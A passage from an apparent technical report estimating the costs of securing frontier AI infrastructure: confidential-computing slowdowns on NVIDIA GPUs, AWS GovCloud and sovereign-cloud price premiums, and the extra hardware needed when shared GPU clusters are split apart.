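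The gap between the two papers is harder to explain, because they used different models, software and chips. Verma and Drean also made only one run per setting, usually with 80–100 measured steps. Megatron is closer to what a frontier developer would use for its main training runs, so 11–13% is the better guide to the overhead inside each server. The higher figures are more relevant to the many small fine-tuning jobs in a research program, at least until engineers adapt the software.

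### The study that found a 41-fold slowdown

A year earlier, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had reported far larger slowdowns. A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the protected area of a processor in which CC runs. With four GPUs, protection made a training iteration take 8.68 times as long on average across six models, and 41.6 times as long for the language model GPT-2-XL. With eight GPUs, an iteration took 16 times as long on average and 81.8 times as long for GPT-2-XL. The averages are probably geometric means, since with four GPUs two of the six models slowed more than 41-fold and the arithmetic mean would be at least 16.

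These figures come from an emulation, because NVIDIA had not released drivers that could protect several GPUs together. Lee and colleagues wrote their own GPU programs to encrypt, decrypt and authenticate the gradients exchanged over NVLink. They checked the emulation against real CC on one H100, the only GPU named in their description of the setup, and the training times agreed to within 16%. But one GPU has no other GPU to exchange gradients with, so the check covered traffic between CPU and GPU and left out the NVLink traffic that caused nearly all of the slowdown.

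The study is still useful for its account of how the work multiplies. The GPUs combined their gradients through a ring all-reduce:

1. Each of the n GPUs cuts its gradients into n chunks.
2. Each GPU sends a chunk to its neighbor in the ring, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After n − 1 rounds, every GPU holds the finished total for one chunk.
3. The GPUs pass the finished totals around the ring for another n − 1 rounds, until each has all of them.

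In every round, each GPU encrypts the data it sends and attaches a tag for detecting tampering. It also decrypts the data it receives and checks the tag. With n GPUs, that makes 4(n − 1) protected operations per all-reduce. PyTorch, the training software, starts a new all-reduce whenever it has collected a certain amount of gradient data, so that sending can overlap with computation. GPT-2-XL needed 142 all-reduces per iteration, which on four GPUs comes to 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations. ResNet-50, a small image model, needed five all-reduces, or 60 operations.

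Without protection, the many small transfers took at most 2.6% of GPT-2-XL's running time. With protection, fewer, larger transfers worked better. Lee and colleagues raised PyTorch's limit on transfer size so that GPT-2-XL made 9 transfers per iteration instead of 145. Each transfer then took 1.6 times as much encryption work, but total encryption work fell by 90%.

The paper reports that this change reduced the four-GPU slowdown from 41.6-fold to 3.03-fold. The true improvement may be smaller, because the paper also reports that the change made the protected run 7.31 times faster, which would leave a 5.7-fold slowdown (41.6 / 7.31). On two GPUs, the tuned run took 62% longer than the unprotected one.

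These results come from a different setup than the 11–13% on Blackwell. Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware and retain more than 80% of their bandwidth on large transfers. The emulation ran the encryption as ordinary GPU programs, and computing the tags is largely serial, which suits a GPU badly. The emulation's workload was also very light, so the GPUs had little computation to do between exchanges. Memory limits allowed GPT-2-XL only one example per GPU in each iteration, and unprotected iterations on two GPUs took 0.2–0.8 seconds across the six models, compared with about 14 seconds for Asad and Grunseid's dense model.

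Dividing the work differently reduced the overhead even within the emulation. Fully sharded data parallelism, which splits the weights among the GPUs, needed only five exchanges per iteration for GPT-2-XL. With this method, protection made training on two GPUs 21% slower. Frontier models are too large for one GPU to hold a full copy, so their developers have to split the weights anyway.

The 41-fold figure is therefore better read as a warning to developers who might encrypt GPU links in software because their chips lack the hardware for it. It does not describe any chip that NVIDIA sells.

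### Protected PCIe on Hopper

Hopper chips are in that position, and NVIDIA's solution was to leave the GPU links unencrypted. Its Protected PCIe mode places eight H100 or H200 GPUs and their four NVSwitch chips in one confidential virtual machine. Traffic between the CPU and the GPUs is still encrypted, and attestation covers the configuration of both GPUs and switches. NVIDIA says it removed NVLink encryption for performance reasons.

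Someone who tapped the NVLink connections inside the server could read activations and gradients, and also weights if the GPUs exchange them. Protected PCIe therefore makes guarded rooms even more important.

Lee and colleagues object that the mode works only with all eight GPUs, which is inconvenient for research groups that want to rent two or four. Frontier training runs use whole servers, so the restriction should have little effect on them.

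Verma and Drean's H200 runs did not encrypt NVLink traffic but still lost 18–32% of their throughput, similar to the B300 runs that did encrypt it. The models differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a developer would recover only part of the overhead by giving up encryption between GPUs.

### Loading and swapping models

A GPU has to receive a model's weights from the CPU before it can use them, and CC makes this transfer several times slower. The effect on a whole system depends on how often it loads a model.

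*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) studied very frequent model loading. One H100 served three language models of 7–8 billion parameters but held only one at a time, so it swapped models as requests came in. Each run lasted 20 minutes, and answers were 50 tokens long. The researchers varied the pattern of requests and the rules for grouping them, and set deadlines of 40, 60 or 80 seconds.

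Throughput was 45–70% higher without CC than with it. CC therefore reduced throughput by 31–41%, and making up for the loss would take 45–70% more hardware. With a 40-second deadline, the server finished about 70% of requests in time without CC and 50% with it. With an 80-second deadline, it finished over 90% either way.

Almost all the difference came from loading. Once a model was on the GPU, it processed requests at the same rate in both modes. Even without CC, the GPU spent less than half its time on inference, and loading took up most of the rest. The study is good evidence about servers that constantly swap small models, but it provides little evidence about servers that run one large model for days.

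Loading a large model with 1 terabyte of weights onto eight GPUs in parallel, 125 gigabytes each, would take 2.5 seconds at 50 gigabytes per second per GPU, a typical rate without CC. It would take 12.5 seconds at the 10 gigabytes per second that Asad and Grunseid measured for large encrypted copies.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Asad and Grunseid report a lower encrypted rate of 3.5 gigabytes per second, against 51.6 without CC. At that encrypted rate, loading would take 36 seconds. They do not explain why it is lower than their other encrypted rate, but their other tests suggest that the size of the pieces copied and the number of CPU threads could affect it. Encrypted copies ran at 9.6 gigabytes per second in pieces of 64 megabytes, but at only 1.9 in pieces of 64 kilobytes. Extra CPU threads did not help, because the encryption for each GPU runs on about one CPU core at a time. With 16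 threads, the rate fell from 10.2 to 5.4 gigabytes per second.

Copy speed under CC also depends on the type of CPU memory. Programmers normally speed up copies with pinned memory, which the operating system locks in place so that the GPU can read it directly, but CC prevents direct reads. On a B300, Verma and Drean found that CC slowed copies from pinned memory from 55.7 gigabytes per second to between 4 and 11, and copies from ordinary memory only from 19.2 to 15.0. Software that uses pinned memory would therefore be slower under CC than software that uses ordinary memory. At 15 gigabytes per second, the 1-terabyte model would load in about 8 seconds.

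These delays are trivial for a server that loads a model once a day, since ten extra seconds are about 0.01% of the day. If the server swapped models after every five minutes of work, ten seconds would add about 3%, and the delay at the slowest rate would add 11%. Real differences may be smaller, because eight GPUs loading at 10 gigabytes per second each need 80 gigabytes per second from storage, and slower storage would limit the loading speed with or without CC.

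### Links between servers

Loading a model sends its weights across the path between CPU and GPU once. In a large training run, much of the traffic between servers would have to cross that path at every step.

Clusters normally move data between servers with GPUDirect RDMA (remote direct memory access), which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the CPU. On the Blackwell system that Asad and Grunseid tested, confidential computing (CC) blocks GPUDirect RDMA. Data from a GPU in one server has to go to that server's CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and then to the receiving GPU. Both copies between CPU and GPU use the slow encrypted path. Lee and colleagues expect the CPU's encryption work to become the main bottleneck once training spreads beyond eight GPUs.

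None of the benchmarks measures the resulting slowdown. Asad and Grunseid did not study transfers between servers, Verma and Drean used single servers, and NVIDIA has published results only for inference on up to eight GPUs.

If many servers each trained a copy of the dense 41-billion-parameter model and combined their gradients at every step, each GPU would send and receive roughly 20 gigabytes per step. At two bytes per gradient, a server has 82 gigabytes to combine, or about 10 per GPU, and a ring all-reduce across many servers sends each chunk around roughly twice.

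The exchange takes 0.4 seconds if each GPU has its own 400-gigabit network card, which carries 50 gigabytes per second. It takes 2 seconds if the data goes through the CPU at 10 gigabytes per second, and 4 seconds if sending and receiving also have to share the single core that encrypts for each GPU.

| | Step within the server | Exchange between servers | Total | Extra hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
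| CC off | 13.95 s | 0.4 s | 14.4 s | – |
| CC on, separate cores | 15.8 s | 2.0 s | 17.8 s | 24% |
| CC on, shared core | 15.8 s | 4.1 s | 19.9 s | 39% |

This calculation assumes that the GPUs wait for the whole exchange. Training software is designed to send gradients while the backward pass is still running, and if the exchange overlapped completely with computation, the overhead would stay at 13%. However, the calculation leaves out the work of encrypting data again for the network, and it covers a favorable case in which gradients are combined only once per step. A mixture-of-experts model with experts on different servers has to send activations across the network at many layers, and those exchanges are harder to overlap with computation. Although this is a calculation and not a measurement, it shows that the 11–13% measured on one server is probably a lower bound for a large cluster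 using the same technology.

A related problem affects large inference services that run prefill and decoding on separate servers so that each can specialize. These services send the KV cache from one server to the other, usually over RDMA. Asad and Grunseid expect this to be much harder to set up under CC but did not test it. A developer that had to give up the arrangement would lose its efficiency gains, and a benchmark on one server would not show that loss.

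### Rubin racks and TDISP

NVIDIA's Rubin generation lets a larger group of GPUs exchange protected data without this detour. The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and NVIDIA describes the whole rack as one security domain. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that it is the first rack-scale system with CC across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink. It also reports that each GPU has 3.6 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth, twice that of the Blackwell equivalent.

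NVIDIA gives no training measurements for the rack. Faster links may not reduce the relative overhead if the fixed delays remain. A rack is also small compared with a frontier cluster. A run on 72,000 GPUs would take 1,000 racks, and traffic between them would still go through network cards.

NVIDIA now offers Confidential Bare Metal, which it markets to frontier developers that rent dedicated servers. The developer operates and verifies the machine itself, and the company that owns the hardware stays outside the protected area. Asad and Grunseid, Verma and Drean, and NVIDIA all ran their benchmarks in virtual machines, so their results may not apply to bare-metal servers.

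TDISP, the standard for admitting devices into the protected area, should eventually remove the need to route data through the CPU. If both the GPU and the network card support it, the card could again read and write GPU memory directly. Pinned memory would also regain its advantage, which would speed up model loading.

Support for TDISP is arriving slowly. Lee and colleagues noted in 2025 that it would become part of the PCIe specification only in version 6.0, while the protected GPU servers then available used versions 4.0 and 5.0. In June 2026, Verma and Drean were still waiting for support in software such as the Linux kernel.

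## List prices of government, sovereign and isolated cloud regions

A developer that rents GPUs may also pay more per hour in an isolated region. In August 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) charged 4% more for reserved Blackwell servers in its US government regions than in its US commercial ones. That premium was probably 25% until July. Most other AWS prices are 10–20% higher in the government regions. These regions are still reachable from the internet, so the premiums are weak evidence of what an air-gapped site would cost.

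### From commercial to classified regions

A cloud region is a group of data centers in one area, with its own machines and prices. Commercial regions are open to almost any paying customer. Government, sovereign and isolated regions differ in who may use them, who runs them and what they connect to.

AWS has two government regions, together called GovCloud (US), one in the eastern US and one in the northwest. AWS separates them physically and by network from its other regions and lets only vetted US citizens administer them. GovCloud also has its own login system, so credentials for a commercial account do not work there. AWS checks that each new customer is a US entity, but it allows non-government customers and non-government work, so an American AI developer could rent GPUs there.

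GovCloud is only partly isolated. Customers reach it through public internet addresses, and every account needs a linked commercial account to pay its bills. By default, engineers outside the United States may handle support requests. AWS says in its FAQ that GovCloud has "the same high level of security as other AWS Regions". Customers therefore seem to pay the premium mainly to comply with US rules on export-controlled and other sensitive data. Restricting administration to US citizens may deter some spies, but AWS does not present GovCloud as a defense against a foreign intelligence service.

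A sovereign region is meant to keep data and operations free of foreign control. AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026. Only EU residents operate it, and it can keep running without infrastructure outside the EU, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches Independent European Cloud to Meet Sovereignty Requirements*. Futurum Group's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Debuts with Independent EU Infrastructure* notes that it also has its own billing system, which GovCloud lacks.

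Secret and top-secret regions hold classified government data and have no internet connection. Of the commercial cloud regions, they are the most similar to the air-gapped network in the draft SL5 standard. GovCloud accepts only unclassified data, so its prices are not a valid proxy for theirs.

### Reserved GPU servers

AWS sells advance reservations of GPU servers under the name Capacity Blocks. They allow the cleanest comparison, because AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* gives a price for the same server in both kinds of region. The prices for August 2026 were:

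| Server | US commercial regions | GovCloud | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight B200s | $98.84 per hour | $102.96 per hour | 4.2% |
| Eight B300s | $112.32 per hour | $117.00 per hour | 4.2% |

The GovCloud premium was probably much larger until July 1, 2026. Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026) reported that AWS raised its reservation prices by about 20% that day, and that the new B300 price applied everywhere except GovCloud. Dividing the new commercial prices by 1.2 gives old prices of about $10.30 per hour for each B200 and $11.70 for each B300. GovCloud's August prices were $12.87 and $14.625, both within a tenth of a cent of 25% above the estimated old commercial prices.

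Such a close match for two different chips is unlikely to be a coincidence. AWS opened reservations in GovCloud on June 12 (AWS, 2026). It probably set prices there 25% above its commercial prices, then raised only the commercial prices less than three weeks later.

If so, the premium fell from 25% to 4% overnight, although GovCloud cannot have become that much cheaper to run in that time. The 4% is best read as the premium just after commercial prices jumped. It may have changed since, because AWS says it updates reservation prices according to supply and demand, and it scheduled the next update for October 2026.

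### Tokens, on-demand servers and ordinary machines

Other AWS prices also suggest that the usual markup for GovCloud is well above 4%. AWS sells access to AI models by the token through its Bedrock service. In August 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* listed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at $16.50 per million output tokens in US commercial regions and $19.80 in GovCloud, 20% more. Four of NVIDIA's Nemotron models also cost exactly 20% more in GovCloud, for both input and output.

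Token prices cover hardware, software and possibly a fee to the model's owner, so they measure hosting costs less directly than server prices do. The uniform 20% also looks more like a pricing rule than a calculation of what each model costs to run in GovCloud.

Price trackers suggest a similar premium for H100 servers rented on demand, without a reservation, though less reliably. Holori's *AWS p5.48xlarge Price* gives $55.04 per hour in Northern Virginia in April 2026, and Cloud Mercato gives $66.05 in Mumbai. ec2db's *p5.48xlarge* lists the same rate for GovCloud West as for Mumbai, which implies that GovCloud West costs 20% more than Northern Virginia. However, ec2db's figures for GovCloud West and Mumbai are higher than Cloud Mercato's, apparently because it mixes prices for different operating systems, so the 20% estimate depends on the two regions really having the same price.

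The premium is lower for general-purpose machines, at least in the western region. CloudPrice's *GovCloud (US-West)* puts a basket of common machine types at 10.0% above AWS's cheapest region, and its *GovCloud (US-East)* puts the same basket at 17.8% above. The gap may be smaller between GovCloud and a nearby commercial region, which may not be AWS's cheapest.

The basket costs 7% more in the eastern GovCloud region than in the western one. Isolation cannot explain the difference, because both regions follow the same rules. Reserved B200 servers cost the same in both.

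### The European premium and the exchange rate

According to Futurum Group, AWS estimated that its European Sovereign Cloud would cost 10–15% more than its commercial region in Frankfurt. Futurum Group also says, without comparing specific prices, that customers pay a similar premium for AWS's US government cloud and for comparable services from rival providers.

tecRacer's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud (ESC)* (2026) compared six services and found a premium of about 15% for each. A small virtual machine, for example, cost $42.19 per month in the sovereign cloud and $36.74 in Frankfurt. None of the six was a GPU server, so the result carries over to AI hardware only if AWS applies the same markup there.

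The comparison also depends on the exchange rate, because the sovereign cloud prices are in euros and the Frankfurt prices are in dollars. The rate implied by tecRacer's conversion is about $1.16 per euro. With both sets of prices unchanged, the premium would be about 4% at $1.05 per euro and 18% at $1.20.

Currency may also explain why european.cloud found the sovereign cloud slightly cheaper than Frankfurt for storage, a virtual machine and a database, while tecRacer found it 15% more expensive. european.cloud could not account for the difference. In tecRacer's data, the euro figures for the sovereign cloud are about 1% lower than the dollar figures for Frankfurt, so comparing them without conversion would make the sovereign cloud look slightly cheaper. tecRacer's 15% is therefore more credible.

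### Price differences between ordinary regions

Customers often pay as much extra for a different commercial region as they do for an isolated one:

| Service | Cheaper location | Dearer location | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, eight H100s, reserved, August 2026 | Tokyo or London, $37.76 per hour | United States, $41.53 per hour | 10% |
| AWS, eight H200s, reserved, January 2026 | most regions, $39.80 per hour | Northern California, $49.75 per hour | 25% |
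| AWS, eight H100s, on demand | Northern Virginia, $55.04 per hour | Jakarta, $75.96 per hour | 38% |
| AWS, Nemotron 3 Super, per million output tokens | United States, $0.65 | London, $1.01 | 55% |
| Microsoft, server with AMD processors | western Germany, $7.70 per hour | northern Germany, $10.01 per hour | 30% |

The Northern California figures come from ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. AWS charged the same 25% markup there that GovCloud probably had in June, although the Northern California region has no special isolation. By August the markup had disappeared, and AWS was charging $47.76 for the same H200 server in Northern California and everywhere else it offered one.

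In Germany, France, Norway and Brazil, Microsoft charges about 30% more in one region than in another within the same country. This is further evidence that a regional premium can reflect local market size, spare capacity or what customers will pay. A 20% premium in GovCloud therefore does not show that isolation makes hosting 20% more expensive, because some of that premium might exist in any small region.

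### Missing machines and late GPUs

Developers in GovCloud have fewer types of virtual machine to choose from. CloudPrice lists 1,469 across AWS, of which GovCloud West offers 772 (53%) and GovCloud East 561 (38%). Some of the largest gaps are in recent Intel-based families. This probably matters less to AI developers than one would expect from the percentages, because training and inference need only a few types of GPU server and some ordinary machines to support them.

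When a region lacks a product, buying a substitute can still add more to a customer's bill than the region's price premium does. In August 2026, AWS offered reservations of racks with 72 linked B200s at $10.58 per GPU-hour, but only in Dallas. The cheapest reserved B200 in GovCloud came in an eight-GPU server, at $12.87 per GPU-hour. A developer whose work would run equally well on either system would therefore pay 22% more in GovCloud, even though the eight-GPU server itself costs only 4% more there.

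New GPUs have often reached GovCloud late. AWS began selling A100 servers in its commercial regions in November 2020 and in GovCloud on August 17, 2022, about 21 months later (AWS, 2022). For B200 servers, the delay was at least 11 months. They were on sale commercially by June 5, 2025, when AWS added new payment plans for them (AWS, *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances*, 2025), and AWS announced their arrival in GovCloud West on May 6, 2026 (AWS, 2026).

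The B300 was an exception to this pattern. AWS's April notice, *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances are now available in the AWS GovCloud (US-East)* (2026), listed Oregon as the only commercial region with B300 servers. GovCloud East thus got the B300 before Northern Virginia, and before GovCloud West got the older B200. Late delivery is evidently not a technical consequence of isolation, since AWS can avoid it by giving a government region priority.

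AWS's prices give a rough estimate of the cost of such a delay. AWS rates a B200 server at up to twice the performance of its H200 server, which cost $54.92 per hour in US regions in August 2026. A developer that had to use two H200 servers instead of one B200 server would pay $109.84 per hour rather than $98.84, or 11% more. If the B200 server were only 1.8 times as fast, the two options would cost the same. The delay therefore adds little cost for a developer that can rent as many older servers as it wants, but it is much more serious for one that is short of power or floor space, because two servers take up more of both.

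A developer in a region that got new chips a year late would also wait a year longer for their security features, such as Blackwell's encrypted NVLink or Rubin's rack-wide confidential computing (CC).

Moving to GovCloud also creates work for the developer's own engineers. Services there may have different capabilities from their commercial versions, so software may need changes, and a developer that uses both kinds of region has to maintain two sets of accounts and credentials. Customers that rent models also have fewer to choose from. In August 2026, AWS listed GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 only in commercial regions, although it did offer Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in GovCloud. The narrower choice of models would not affect a frontier developer that runs its own.

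### What a large buyer might pay

The provider's profit margin may vary between regions, so a price premium can differ widely from the extra cost of supplying isolation. Suppose a server costs AWS $60 per hour to supply in a commercial region, where it sells for $99, and $80 per hour in GovCloud, where it sells for $103. The price premium would be 4%, but the cost difference would be 33%. With other margins, the cost difference could be smaller than the premium.

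Frontier developers would also buy on a much larger scale. A reservation in GovCloud can cover at most 64 servers, or 512 GPUs, for up to six months. At the B200 price, the largest reservation would cost about $29 million, of which the 4% premium is a little over $1 million. Its servers would draw roughly a megawatt, while frontier developers now plan data centers in gigawatts. A developer of that size would have to negotiate for whole buildings, with the list price as at most a starting point.

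Contract length can affect the price more than the region does. Holori lists the H100 server at $23.78 per hour with a three-year commitment, 57% below the on-demand price. Holori's *AWS p6-b300.48xlarge Price* shows the same discount for a B300 server, from $142.42 to $61.52 per hour. If a provider added 25% for isolation to the three-year H100 price, the server would cost $29.72 per hour, still 46% less than an unisolated one on demand. A developer comparing an isolated site with its present hosting therefore has to compare prices for the same contract length, or the discount will hide the premium for isolation.

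Scale could raise or lower the premium. Separate login, billing and control systems cost about the same for a thousand GPUs as for a hundred thousand, so their cost per GPU should be far lower at a frontier site. A developer that fills a whole site would also avoid paying for machines that a provider keeps idle for a small group of government customers. But a site built to the draft SL5 standard would need an air gap, shielded rooms and a physical cap on outgoing data, none of which AWS includes in GovCloud.

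AWS plans to spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing infrastructure for government sites. That total pays for computing capacity as well as isolation, so it cannot be used to calculate the premium for isolation.

A provider might also charge extra for servers with CC. A customer that rents by the hour would pay this surcharge in addition to paying for the extra hours that protected work takes. A developer that owns its servers would not pay the surcharge, but its work would still run more slowly.

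Combined with the 13% longer training steps that Asad and Grunseid measured, a 4% regional premium would make training cost 18% more than on unprotected servers in a commercial region. With a 25% premium, it would cost 41% more.

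## Usage records of shared clusters and the cost of splitting them

Dividing a cluster with security boundaries leaves more of its machines idle. Records from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba suggest that separating urgent work from work that can wait requires roughly 18–30% more machines. A frontier developer leaving a public cloud would probably need far fewer extra machines, since its largest training runs already use dedicated clusters.

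### Why one pool needs fewer machines

Demand for machines varies by chance, so a pool needs a margin above its average load. When several groups of jobs share machines, a busy moment in one group often coincides with a quiet one in another, and the pool can manage with a smaller margin. van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, explain the usual formula for this, the square-root staffing rule. If jobs keep R machines busy on average, the pool needs about

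R + b√R

machines. A higher b means that fewer jobs have to wait. With b = 2, only 2–3% of them do.

Suppose a developer has an average of 10,000 independent jobs running, each on one GPU. The margin is 2 × √10,000 = 200 GPUs, or 2%. If the developer splits the cluster into four pools of 2,500 jobs, each pool needs a margin of 100 GPUs. The split raises the total from 10,200 to 10,400 GPUs, an increase of about 2%.

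Splitting a cluster requires far more extra capacity when jobs are large. The same average load could come from ten jobs that use 1,000 GPUs each. R is then 10, and one pool needs room for 10 + 2√10 = 16.3 jobs, a margin of 63%. Four pools that average 2.5 jobs each need room for 5.7 jobs per pool, or 22.6 in total, which is 39% more than the single pool needs.

The rule is only rough when R is this small. A pool can't hold 5.7 jobs, so the choice is between one pool with room for 17 jobs and four pools with room for six each, which take 41% more hardware. Jobs would also wait more often in the small pools, 4.7% of the time instead of 3.1%, according to the exact formula for the same model. Each small pool would need room for seven jobs to keep waits as rare as in the large pool, which would raise the hardware increase to 65%.

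These figures assume that jobs arrive at random and should start at once. A frontier developer plans its big training runs in advance and can make them queue, so it is unlikely to keep 6,000 GPUs free for an unscheduled run. The 39% is better read as the overhead of never making a large job wait. If demand is more volatile than the rule assumes, the margin has to grow, a problem that *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) examines.

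### When demand rises everywhere at once

Pooling cancels out only independent swings in demand, and people tend to use AI at the same hours. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that requests to hosted open-weight models were lowest between 6 and 8 in the morning and highest between 3 and 4 in the afternoon. Two services with the same daily peak need almost as many machines on a shared cluster as on separate ones.

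In *Day 6*, an account of its inference service from early 2025, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek reports that the service occupied an average of 226.75 nodes over 24 hours on February 27–28, with a peak of 278, 23% above the average. Each node is a server with eight H800 GPUs.

Random variation alone would have required a margin of about 0.7%. The service produced 168 billion tokens that day, at 20–22 tokens per second per answer, so about 90,000 answers must have been in progress at any moment. The square-root rule with b = 2 gives this margin for that many independent jobs.

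Use of different clusters can also rise and fall together for other reasons. The best evidence comes from a six-month record of Alibaba's shared fleet of 155,410 GPUs, which Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) analyzed and released in *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale*. In *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, Li (2026) used this record to model each cluster's hourly power use and compared the swings of the whole group with those that independent clusters would produce. The ratio for ten clusters was 1.75, where 1 means independence and ten equal clusters in perfect step would give 3.16. Daily and weekly patterns accounted for only about 15% of the excess, changes in capacity accounted for another 20%, and the rest is unexplained.

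Different kinds of work within a single cluster had a ratio of 0.65, which means that their swings partly offset each other, as would happen if training jobs took up GPUs as inference jobs released them. The numbers come from modeled power, an imperfect stand-in for demand. Still, they suggest that a developer loses less than the square-root rule predicts by splitting a fleet into similar clusters, and more than it predicts by giving each kind of work its own cluster.

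### Urgent work and work that can wait

At night, when fewer people use its models, DeepSeek moves nodes from inference to research and training. An isolated inference cluster could not do this. It would still need 278 nodes for the daily peak, and on average 18% of its capacity would be unused.

To do the same amount of research, DeepSeek would need about 51 other nodes running around the clock. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, they would cost about $19,700 per day, on top of the $87,072 it reports for inference.

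These figures cover one day at one company, and the true loss could be larger. They count the nodes assigned to inference, which may not have been fully busy. DeepSeek also assigns all of its nodes to inference at the daytime peak, so users may have wanted more than 278 nodes could deliver. A cluster built for their full demand would have had a larger share of its nodes idle at night.

Google found a similar effect on ordinary servers a decade earlier. Its cluster manager, Borg, runs user-facing services and less urgent batch jobs on the same machines. Google simulated separating the two, using October 2014 data from 15 clusters of at least 5,000 machines each. For each cluster, the simulation removed machines at random until the jobs no longer fit, and repeated this 11 times. With services and batch jobs in separate clusters, the median cluster needed 20–30% more machines.

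Sharing saves machines because services reserve capacity for rare spikes, and Borg lends the unused part to batch jobs. The simulation packed the jobs from a single moment, so it did not capture the shift in work between day and night that DeepSeek exploits. Google also tested giving its largest users their own clusters, which would have taken 20–150% more machines. Processors in shared clusters ran about 3% slower than those in dedicated ones, a loss that a developer would recover by separating its clusters.

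Alibaba's record shows that the same practice is worth about as much on GPUs. Its 81 departments reserve GPUs for daytime peaks, special events and as backup for failures. Jobs with guaranteed access occupied 68% of the fleet on average. Alibaba fills the gaps with cheaper jobs that it can interrupt, which raised occupancy to 93%. If those jobs had to run on separate machines, Alibaba would need at least 25% more GPUs. The gaps were larger on H800s, which Alibaba uses almost entirely for generative AI, and interruptible jobs raised occupancy there from 55% to 87%.

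However, an occupied GPU may still be doing nothing. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) reports that 52.7% of the job executions in Alibaba's record never became ready to compute, even though they had been given enough GPUs. Those executions may have been short, so the share of GPU time wasted could be quite different from 52.7%. But some of the capacity that Alibaba recovered by filling gaps probably produced no useful work, which would make the 25% figure too high by that amount.

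| Record | What a wall would separate | Extra machines |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, one day in 2025 | Inference from research and training | 18% |
| Google, 15 clusters, 2014 | User-facing services from batch jobs | 20–30% |
| Google, 2014 | The largest users from everyone else | 20–150% |
| Alibaba, six months | Guaranteed jobs from interruptible ones | at least 25% |

It is encouraging that the first two rows agree with the last, because the companies used different hardware and ran different work. In each case, the saving depends on having enough flexible work to fill the gaps. A developer whose jobs were all urgent would gain little from sharing, so it would lose much less by splitting its cluster.

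### Many models on few GPUs

*Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that pooling cut the number of GPUs by 82% in Alibaba's model marketplace. This figure applies to models that hardly anyone uses. Of the 779 models in the data, 94% received only 1.35% of the requests but held 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs, because each model had GPUs reserved for it.

Sharing those GPUs is hard because many models are busy at once. In a typical case, each model gets a request every 27 seconds and takes 17 seconds to answer it, so about 47 of 100 such models are answering at any moment. A system that switches models only between requests would need about 47 GPUs for them, or roughly one for every two models. Aegaeon switches between tokens, so it can pause one model partway through an answer, load another, and return to the first before its user notices a delay. In tests, this let one GPU handle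 up to seven models.

Alibaba used the system for 47 models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. It reduced the number of H20 GPUs these models needed from 1,192 to 213. Average GPU utilization over 70 hours was 48%, compared with 13–34% before. A security rule that gave each model its own machines again would multiply the number of GPUs by 5.6.

Even for Alibaba, though, the effect on the whole fleet would be modest, since an 82% saving on 17.7% of the GPUs frees 14.5% of the total. A frontier developer serves most of its customers with a few heavily used models, which can keep their GPUs busy without such techniques. But its researchers may well keep dozens of experimental versions available for occasional use, and the lesson does apply to those.

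Confidential computing (CC) would also make this kind of pooling less effective, because Aegaeon depends on loading models in under a second. The average model in the marketplace has 25 gigabytes of weights. Loading them would take 2.5 seconds under CC, at the 10 gigabytes per second that Asad and Grunseid measured, compared with half a second without it. A developer that adopted both CC and strict separation would therefore lose some of the pooling still possible within each separated part of the cluster.

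### How busy shared and dedicated clusters are

Usage records show little sign that shared clusters keep their GPUs much busier than dedicated ones do. A large difference would make leaving a public cloud expensive. Zhang and Liao cite a review that puts GPU utilization at 25–50% in production clusters at Alibaba, Microsoft and other companies. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) found that half of the jobs on a university cluster with 319 GPUs kept the GPU's processing cores less than 5% busy on average.

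At Alibaba, the median for online inference was 6%. That figure is a poor guide to chatbots, because older models, such as those that recommend products, account for about 70% of the GPU time in this category. Alibaba's language model, Qwen, had a median of 26%.

The size and type of job seem to affect GPU utilization more than who owns the cluster. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster that served a single language-model project. Jobs on 17–32 nodes, mostly continued pretraining, had a median GPU utilization of 98.4%, while small jobs spent most of their time below 20%. These percentages count a GPU as busy even when it works inefficiently, so a large training run may not get close to full performance from its GPUs, but it leaves almost none of them idle to lend.

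Sharing a cluster can even disrupt such a run. The developers of the open model Apertus 1.5 trained it on Alps, a Swiss supercomputer with many other users. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that for a time training could continue only at night and on weekends, on a schedule that changed at short notice. A dedicated cluster would have avoided these restrictions.

Li and colleagues left the pretraining of the largest models out of their record because it "typically runs on dedicated clusters". A frontier developer that moves a pretraining run from a dedicated cluster to a hardened dedicated cluster loses no benefit from pooling. If it also rents extra GPUs for busy weeks, it would lose that option, since an isolated site cannot draw on a cloud provider's spare machines.

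### Which walls would cost a frontier developer most

Training now includes inference, so separating the two would split a single training run. In reinforcement learning, a model uses inference to attempt many tasks, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run on about 10,500 GPUs that used between 3.9 and 5.4 inference GPUs for every training GPU, so inference took up 80–84% of the hardware.

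The Beam team changed the size of the trainer during the run. If a barrier between training and inference had fixed each at its largest size, the run would have needed about 11,000 GPUs, 5% more than it used, assuming the total otherwise stayed constant. The draft SL5 standard does not require such a barrier. Its Weight Enclaves can hold both training and inference, so a developer can avoid needing the extra GPUs by keeping them in the same enclave.

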